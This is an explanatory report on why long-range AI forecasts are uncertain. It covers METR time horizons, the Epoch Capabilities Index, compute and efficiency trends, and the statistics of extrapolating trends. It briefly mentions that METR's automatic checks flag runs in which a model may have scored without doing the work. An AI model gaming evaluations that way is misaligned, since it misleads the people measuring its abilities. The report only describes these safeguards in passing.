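# Why AI progress is hard to predict far ahead: exponential trends, AI-assisted research and investment

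## What is being predicted, and why errors grow with distance

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. For the next year or two, forecasters mostly take a measure of past progress that has grown by a roughly steady percentage each year and assume it will keep growing at that rate. Forecasting five or ten years ahead also requires estimating how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, and whether companies and governments will keep paying for faster growth.

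Forecasters disagree widely. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on a stay inside the AI company. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project then all came to expect AI that can take over AI research by the end of 2027, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The same month the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts behind such forecasts mislead people about both what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly a result of people forecasting different things.

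### Scores, abilities and milestones

A forecast may be about a benchmark score, a real-world ability or a milestone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Anyone can check a prediction that some model will solve 90% of the set by next December, so nearly all the trend lines in AI forecasting are fitted to benchmark results. Kwa and colleagues (2025) acknowledge at the start of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that it remains unclear what these scores imply about useful work.

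A real-world ability means being able to do a job as it arises in practice, often with vague instructions and nobody to check the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a rare measurement of such ability. The company estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents (AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Using these figures and similar ones from Google, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark results would suggest lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

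That comparison is rough. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he inferred the benchmark figure from a general capability score. METR's task lengths are also based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times.

A milestone is a threshold in the world at large. Full automation of AI research matters most for long-range forecasts, and even that has several versions. The AI Futures Project defines a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Others, as thezvi points out, mean the first large effect on the physical world, or the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The choice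 of threshold can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

Nobody can fit a trend to an ability that AI does not yet have. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recalls a table of important AI capabilities, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI already does to some minimal standard and badly for other tasks, which he expects to produce most of the future economic gains.

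### Two measures of capability

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve of the model's success against that time, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model has even odds of completing the kind of task that takes a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of all two-hour jobs.

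A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. METR's original suite consisted mostly of software and research tasks. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision. It estimated a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, making coffee in the real world. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

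Single benchmarks also wear out. Once the best models all score near 100%, the test no longer separates them. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one score per model that combines 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), exploits the fact that many models have taken the same tests: their results reveal which tests are harder, and a model then earns a higher index for doing well on the hard ones. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

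$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the steepness with which scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI share a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so a model that climbs from ECI 140 to ECI 150 should go from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second.

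Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and Epoch AI describes an ECI value as an abstract number. Naam notes that, among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A straight line on an ECI chart is therefore an exponential on a time-horizon chart, so a steady climb in ECI is easy to misread as slow progress.

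### What goes into a model

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. Erdil dates the first systems to use more than 10²⁴ operations to around 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year and that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these two trends have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year for a decade.

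Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. If a new method matches last year's score with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a training run that uses four times the operations and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to get 11.25, then round down to a cautious tenfold growth a year. They add that nobody knows how effective compute turns into ability. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or something in between.

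### Three shapes of growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage over each equal period, so its doubling time is constant. Training compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then flattens toward a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. The share of households that own a telephone grows this way because it cannot pass 100%.

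In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three, and so on. The doubling times add up to 24 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. Real systems run into some limit before that, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and the curve bends into an S, but nobody knows where it would bend for AI that improves AI.

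These shapes are hard to tell apart from early data. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year, but one grows exponentially, one logistically with a ceiling of 10, and one hyperbolically. After six months they are at 1.41, 1.43 and 1.33, and those differences are well within the noise of most AI measurements. At two years the exponential quantity has reached 4 and the logistic one 3.6, while the hyperbolic one no longer has a finite value. At ten years the exponential quantity is at 1,024 and the logistic one is still just under 10.

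### How a difference in rate compounds

Forecasters who agree that growth is exponential can still make very different predictions. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table with two doubling times for the 50% time horizon, about 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of $2^{t/T}$ over a time t, so the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 17 a year at the shorter doubling time and about 3.6 at the longer one.

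The table below projects both rates forward from 320 minutes, METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 1 |
| 1 | 93 hours | 19 hours | about 5 |
| 3 | 14 working years | 6 working weeks | about 110 |
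| 5 | 4,200 working years | 1.7 working years | about 2,500 |

After one year, the two forecasts are barely far enough apart to tell them apart by measurement. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a more than fourfold range. After five years, one forecast describes a project for a single employee and the other describes a project that would occupy a large company for a year.

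An error in the starting level matters much less. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At either growth rate, growth offsets that cut in one to two months, however far ahead the forecast reaches. Even Naam's factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take between 15 months and 2.7 years if the gap stayed constant, but he reports that it is widening.

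Errors in the rate have no such limit. When METR revised its task suite for the January table, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which multiplies a five-year extrapolation by 14. Genewein and colleagues round the annual growth in effective compute from a factor of 11.25 down to 10, which lowers their ten-year total by a factor of three. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, where they assumed threefold. Using that estimate would multiply the ten-year total by about 1,000. With margins this wide, they write, a mean or median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

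### Inputs, feedback and money

So far, this section has assumed that the growth rate is uncertain but fixed. There is reason to doubt that it will stay fixed over ten years, because the trends depend on growing inputs, AI may become one of those inputs, and funding for the others depends on what people expect of AI.

Training compute has grown so fast because companies bought more chips every year. If their hardware spending stayed at its present level, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures. After one year, effective compute would be a factor of 2.5 below the current trend, and companies have already ordered much of the hardware that will arrive in that time. After ten years, it would be a factor of about 9,500 below. The trend can therefore last a decade only if a hardware budget of $1 billion grows to $9.5 trillion,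 or if something else makes up the difference.

AI itself might speed up AI development. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's researchers concluded that AI development at Anthropic, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the figure is right, the doubled pace would add one extra year of progress at the old speed over the next year. Over ten years it would add ten extra years if the factor stays at two, fewer if AI's help runs into diminishing returns, and far more if each improvement in AI makes the next one larger, which is the hyperbolic case.

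AI development needs money for chips, power and salaries, and the people who provide it are betting on AI that does not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues count this investment as real evidence about the future, because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong. They also list as a limit of forecasting that forecasts affect what they predict. This matters little within a year, because investors who change their minds this winter will have little effect on the data centres that open next summer. But ten years is long enough for several rounds of spending, and investors will decide on each based on what the last one earned and what they expect at the time. A confident forecast of rapid progress can attract money that helps to make it true. It can also frighten companies or governments into slowing or pausing development, which, as thezvi notes, delays the milestones.

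## The measured trends and the case that they will continue

Short-range forecasts of AI mostly extend one of two series, METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both began to rise faster around the start of 2024, and neither has slowed since. Their usefulness for forecasting depends on how METR and Epoch AI build them and on what has made them rise.

### From task times to a doubling time

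METR first times people on each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's human time is two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

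METR then wraps the model in a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and passes back the results of its actions, and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model attempts every task in the main suite six times, about a thousand runs in all. Automatic checks flag runs in which the model may have earned its score without doing the work, and human reviewers examine those runs and correct the scores.

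With human times and success rates in hand, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which it gives 0.8.

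These curves can be very shallow, so a model with a long horizon can still fail many much shorter tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success on tasks that take a person 14 hours and 80% on tasks that take one hour. On that curve, making a task 14 times shorter multiplies the odds of success by four, so the model should succeed on 94% of four-minute tasks. It should also complete about 20% of tasks that take a person five working weeks, if the curve holds that far out.

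The failures are also unevenly spread. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line through them. The line represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

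The procedure assumes that the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supported this assumption, reporting that models almost always completed tasks that take people a few minutes and that success fell steadily as human time rose. METR attributed this to AI agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

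METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and fitted this relationship to the data instead of assuming it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose in near proportion to the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

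The leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may have made their progress in those years look faster than it was. The easy stretch cannot explain the growth since then, which was on tasks where each tenfold jump is harder.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

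An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times it recorded for long tasks are shorter than other people would need, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### The time-horizon series since GPT-4

| Model | Release or announcement | 50% time horizon |
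|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's table of January 2026, which predates the March correction. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, so Claude Opus 4.6 is the latest model in the table with a usable estimate, though that estimate is rough.

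From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, an average of one doubling every four and a half months. The doubling time was nearly six months up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over three months afterwards.

METR's fitted lines, which use many more models, show the same pattern. The January table gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a change from about threefold growth a year to about tenfold.

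The recent speed-up is harder to see at 80% success. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50%, but on it or slightly below it at 80%. The 50% figure for the newest models depends most on the longest tasks, where METR has few tasks and many of the human completion times are guesses, so the 80% figure deserves at least as much trust.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to the longer and more open-ended tasks described earlier. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support continued exponential improvement on tasks where a program can check the answer. They give much less reason to expect it in choosing a research direction, where the result may take months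 to judge.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula in the previous section links one model's capability to one benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them all together by looking for the values that bring the expected scores closest to the models' actual scores.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model and a middle one were both tested on benchmark A, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on benchmark B. The middle model's scores link the two benchmarks to one scale, so the old and new models can be placed on it too. Because the curve is nearly flat close to 100%, the harder benchmarks determine the newest models' positions.

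GPT-4 scored about 126 on this scale, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scored about 142, and GPT-5 scored 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

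Two newer models now top the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The index rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, still about 15 points a year, so the faster pace has lasted more than two years without a clear further increase. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, however, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to a METR passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

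Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none in a fourth, the WeirdML V2 benchmark. Companies have focused their training on programming and mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. Models take WeirdML V2 without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could have missed a moderate speed-up.

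### How fast the inputs have grown

Training compute has the longest and steadiest record. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, which is growth by a factor of 4 to 5.3 a year. For comparison, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.4 a year.

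Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it doesn't appear in purchase records. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction to estimate how much less compute later models needed to match earlier models' scores. The compute required halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

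Estimates for newer models reach tenfold a year or more, partly because they hold different things fixed. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem has halved in size every three months, a 16-fold reduction a year. That figure probably overstates the gain in training efficiency, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and a small model's size does not reflect the compute used to train the large one.

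The price users pay for a given level of AI performance falls as algorithms improve, models shrink, chips get cheaper and sellers compete. Epoch AI (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across other tests and levels of performance, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, so they may not last.

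Cheaper hardware explains little of this. By Todd's figures, the price of computing has historically fallen about 30% a year, but it rose 30% over four months in early 2026. The newest ability can also be expensive even as the price of last year's ability falls. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor.

### The argument for continued exponential growth

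AI capability will keep rising steadily only if effective compute keeps growing by about the same percentage each year and each doubling keeps producing a similar gain. Compute has grown this way for more than a decade, and better algorithms have increased effective compute further. Over that time, developers changed methods more than once and found new sources of improvement when old ones ran low. Organisations using different tests and statistics have found similar rates of progress. Anyone who expects the trend to break next year therefore has to name a new cause, or an existing one that has not broken the trend so far but will next year.

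Each measured series supports a different part of this argument.

| Series | Measured change | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5.3 times a year, 2010–2024 | Inputs grow at steady rates |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times a year to 2023, with later estimates above 10 | Inputs grow at steady rates, though less certainly |
| Price of a fixed capability | 9 to 900 times lower a year | Efficiency gains reach products that people buy |
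| ECI | about 8 points a year, then 15 | Each multiplication of effective compute buys a similar gain |
| OpenAI's text-prediction scores | little change from 2023 to 2025, then improvement | New methods replace exhausted ones |
| 50% time horizon | doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 89 days since 2024 | Separate measures agree |

The evidence for a steady return on effective compute is weaker than it looks. The ECI has risen in roughly straight lines while effective compute grew exponentially, as expected if capability were linear in the logarithm of effective compute. *METR Time Horizons* cites a similar finding by Whitfill and colleagues, that training compute and time horizons have both historically grown by a factor of three to four a year. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear to move together, whether or not one causes the other.

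The 2024 speed-up makes the simplest form of the relationship harder to defend, because the pace of progress nearly doubled without a matching speed-up in training compute. If effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the earlier ECI pace of 8 points a year corresponds to about 7.5 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 15 points a year would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year. Physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year, so efficiency would have to rise about 26-fold a year.

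Efficiency may have risen that fast. The 16-fold annual fall in model size and the steep fall in prices make such a figure more plausible. The new training methods may also have taught models the skills these benchmarks test, and each tenfold increase in effective compute may now add more points than it used to. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Rapid efficiency gains can continue as long as researchers keep finding them, while after a one-time improvement in what training targets, the index would stay higher but eventually go back to rising at its old rate.

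The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection to calling any of these lines straight. It argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, extrapolate the seven-month doubling of time horizons to AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. But the trend implies only that the tasks will be about 5,000 times longer for a person, and Nguyen and Fithian's result shows that equal ratios of length are not equal steps in difficulty. The objection matters little for forecasting next year's score, but a great deal for inferring what AI will be able to do from a score forecast ten years out.

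An unusual disclosure by OpenAI provides evidence that developers replace exhausted methods. The company published how well its base models predict text. A base model has completed pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but has had no further training. OpenAI measures prediction by log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the words that came next.

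*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Yet METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models grew 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. On this reading, nearly all the progress came from training after the base model and from letting models reason before they answer. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large.

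If the series is right, a forecaster who watched only pretraining in 2024 would have predicted stagnation and been badly wrong. But the series may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that it had little text to test the models on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into units during the period, which can shift the scores. Even if new methods have replaced old ones in time so far, the next may arrive late.

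*METR Time Horizons* explains how growth could slow in one of these methods, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than a company's total training compute only while it is a small share of that total. Suppose it starts at 10% and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. After two and a half years it would use all the compute, and could then grow no faster than the total. The essay therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The ECI shows no slowdown through September 2026. One possible reason is that pretraining is producing gains again.

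The ECI and the time horizon agree closely. At Naam's rate of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon, 15 points a year means a doubling every 4 months, and the earlier 8 points a year means a doubling every 7.5 months. METR's original estimate was 7 months, and most recent estimates lie between 3 and 4.5 months. The results would be unlikely to match this well if the two teams had made unrelated mistakes.

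The two series could still share a mistake, because both measure the same models and lean towards programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check. Their agreement is good evidence that progress on such work has sped up, but little evidence about other work. A common cause such as reinforcement learning could also slow both series at once. Company revenue is a more independent check, since customers pay for useful results. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But revenue also rises when more people learn about a product that has not improved.

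### How much more input each year's gain needs

If capability is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, the relationship is

$$C = a + b \log_{10} E$$

where C is the ECI, E is effective compute, and a and b are constants. Growth of 11.25-fold a year in E, with 15 points a year in C, gives b a value of about 14 points for every tenfold increase. The first year's 15 points take effective compute from 1 to 11.25. The second year's take it from 11.25 to 127, and the fifth year ends at about 180,000. Every year brings the same gain and needs an addition about 11 times larger than the year before.

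Taking logarithms of the growth factors gives shares that add up, so we can divide the 15 points among their sources. Spending, which grows 2.5 times a year, contributes 5.7 points. Cheaper hardware, a factor of 1.5 a year, contributes 2.5, and efficiency, which triples each year, contributes 6.8. Five years of spending growth at this rate requires a hardware budget about 100 times larger.

If hardware spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the index would rise by about 9 points a year, and the 80% time horizon would double every six and a half months instead of every four. If physical compute stopped growing too, efficiency gains alone would double the time horizon about every nine months. On these figures, the end of the spending boom would slow AI progress to roughly its 2019 to 2023 pace, which was still exponential, and this is the best reason to doubt forecasts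 of a sudden stop.

The calculation assumes that efficiency would keep rising threefold a year without more compute. This is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new methods. The result also depends on the size of the efficiency gains. If efficiency has risen 26-fold a year since 2024, growth in spending accounts for only about a fifth of recent progress, and a freeze would slow progress by 3 points a year instead of 5.7. Forecasters who agree on every point of the ECI chart can therefore disagree by a factor of two about how much progress depends on growth in spending.

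This uncertainty makes little difference for the next year or two, because a moderate change in efficiency growth would move the index by only a few points. A five-year extrapolation holds only if the hundredfold increase in spending happens or efficiency improves fast enough to replace it. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the present expansion can continue until around 2030, after which growth at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars.

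## How far a fitted trend can be trusted

The AI trends are only a few years old, so most evidence on how well such trends extrapolate comes from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 53 products, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each past year, they used the few years before it to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

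### Why the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. An ordinary trend line implies that costs return to the line after an unusually good year, whereas in a random walk the gain is permanent. Random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short range.

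To make a forecast, they take the latest value and add the average yearly change of the past m years, once for every year ahead. Over t years, new shocks add K²t to the variance of the error. The average change is itself uncertain because it comes from only m noisy years, and each further year of extrapolation repeats the mistake. That adds K²t²/m, so the total is

$$\text{error variance after } t \text{ years} = K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

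METR's time-horizon series covers about seven years, so m is about 7. Two years ahead, the bracket equals 2.6 and the typical error (one standard deviation) is 1.6K. Ten years ahead, the bracket equals 24.3 and the typical error is 4.9K, about three times as large. Because these are errors in a logarithm, tripling the error cubes the factor by which the forecast is off. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2 after two years, they are typically off by a factor of about 8 after ten.

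The size of K matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to two technologies from the study, again with seven years of data.

| Technology | K | Typical miss after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 3.3 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | factor of 3.8 | factor of 11 | factor of 60 |

Transistor costs fell about 150-fold per decade, so a ten-year forecast that is off by a factor of 3.3 is still useful. DNA sequencing costs fell about 4,400-fold per decade, and a forecast that is off by a factor of 60 in either direction puts the fall anywhere from about 70-fold to more than 250,000-fold.

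AI progress probably varies around its trend more like DNA sequencing than like transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have noisier trends, and even METR's slower estimate, a doubling every 196 days, is faster than anything in their data. Real squared errors were also about twice as large as the formula gives, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. The study also excluded 13 products whose costs showed no clear decline over the whole record, but a forecaster at the start could not have known which products those would be.

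Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used longer records, up to 16 years. In a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last values, so adding points between them doesn't make it more accurate. METR can reduce its measurement error by testing twenty models in a year, but it still has only seven years of history from which to estimate the underlying rate.

This affects the choice between METR's doubling time for the whole series and the faster one for models since 2024. The typical error of a fit to two years of data is 25% larger than that of a seven-year fit for forecasts two years ahead, and 57% larger for forecasts ten years ahead. The shorter fit may still be the better choice for next year if the rate changed in 2024, because the older data would then be misleading, but it is a weak basis for a forecast of 2036.

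Forecasting AI progress from inputs such as training compute may not be much more accurate than forecasting it from dates. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this law with forecasts from dates alone, and in the vast majority of cases the two missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Training compute has grown so steadily over time that AI forecasts based on it may likewise make similar errors to forecasts based on dates.

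### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The random walk assumes that the average growth rate stays the same. A logistic curve breaks this assumption, and it does so in a way that is nearly invisible at first. With ceiling L and early growth rate r, the curve is

$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth per year starts to fall. Long before that date, the curve is almost the same as the exponential $L e^{r(t-t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives exactly 1 − y/L, so a logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling lies only 5% below the matching exponential. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The gap between the curves reaches a factor of two only at half the ceiling, when the growth rate has already halved.

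A logistic curve takes 4.2 of its early doubling times to grow from 5% to 50% of its ceiling. That is about one year at METR's faster rate and 2.3 years at its slower one. An exponential forecast made at the 5% point would be too high by a factor of about two by then, which is a tolerable error. Ten years after the 5% point, the exponential would have grown at least 400,000-fold and the logistic curve about 20-fold.

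A forecaster also cannot find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve. If measured progress is 5% below the exponential trend, the implied ceiling is 20 times the present level. A 10% shortfall implies a ceiling of 10 times the present level, and no shortfall implies no ceiling. For this reason, METR warns that fitting only the left side of a logistic curve can turn small differences in the data into wildly different ceilings.

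*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four curves to METR's data: an exponential, two that accelerate faster, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. The dates below are average forecasts of when the 50% time horizon will reach one month and 125 years of human work.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
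| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The forecasts from the three curves that keep rising differ by ten months for the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years for the farther one. A METR researcher replied that data from older models, back to 2019, would probably rule out some of the curve shapes. Moss added those models, and the curves still fit about equally well. Moss also tried a hyperbolic curve. The estimated date at which it becomes infinite hardly moved from the one assumed at the outset, so the data neither support nor exclude that kind of runaway growth.

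### A slowdown forecast and what happened to it

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR had put the inflection point of such a curve far in the future.

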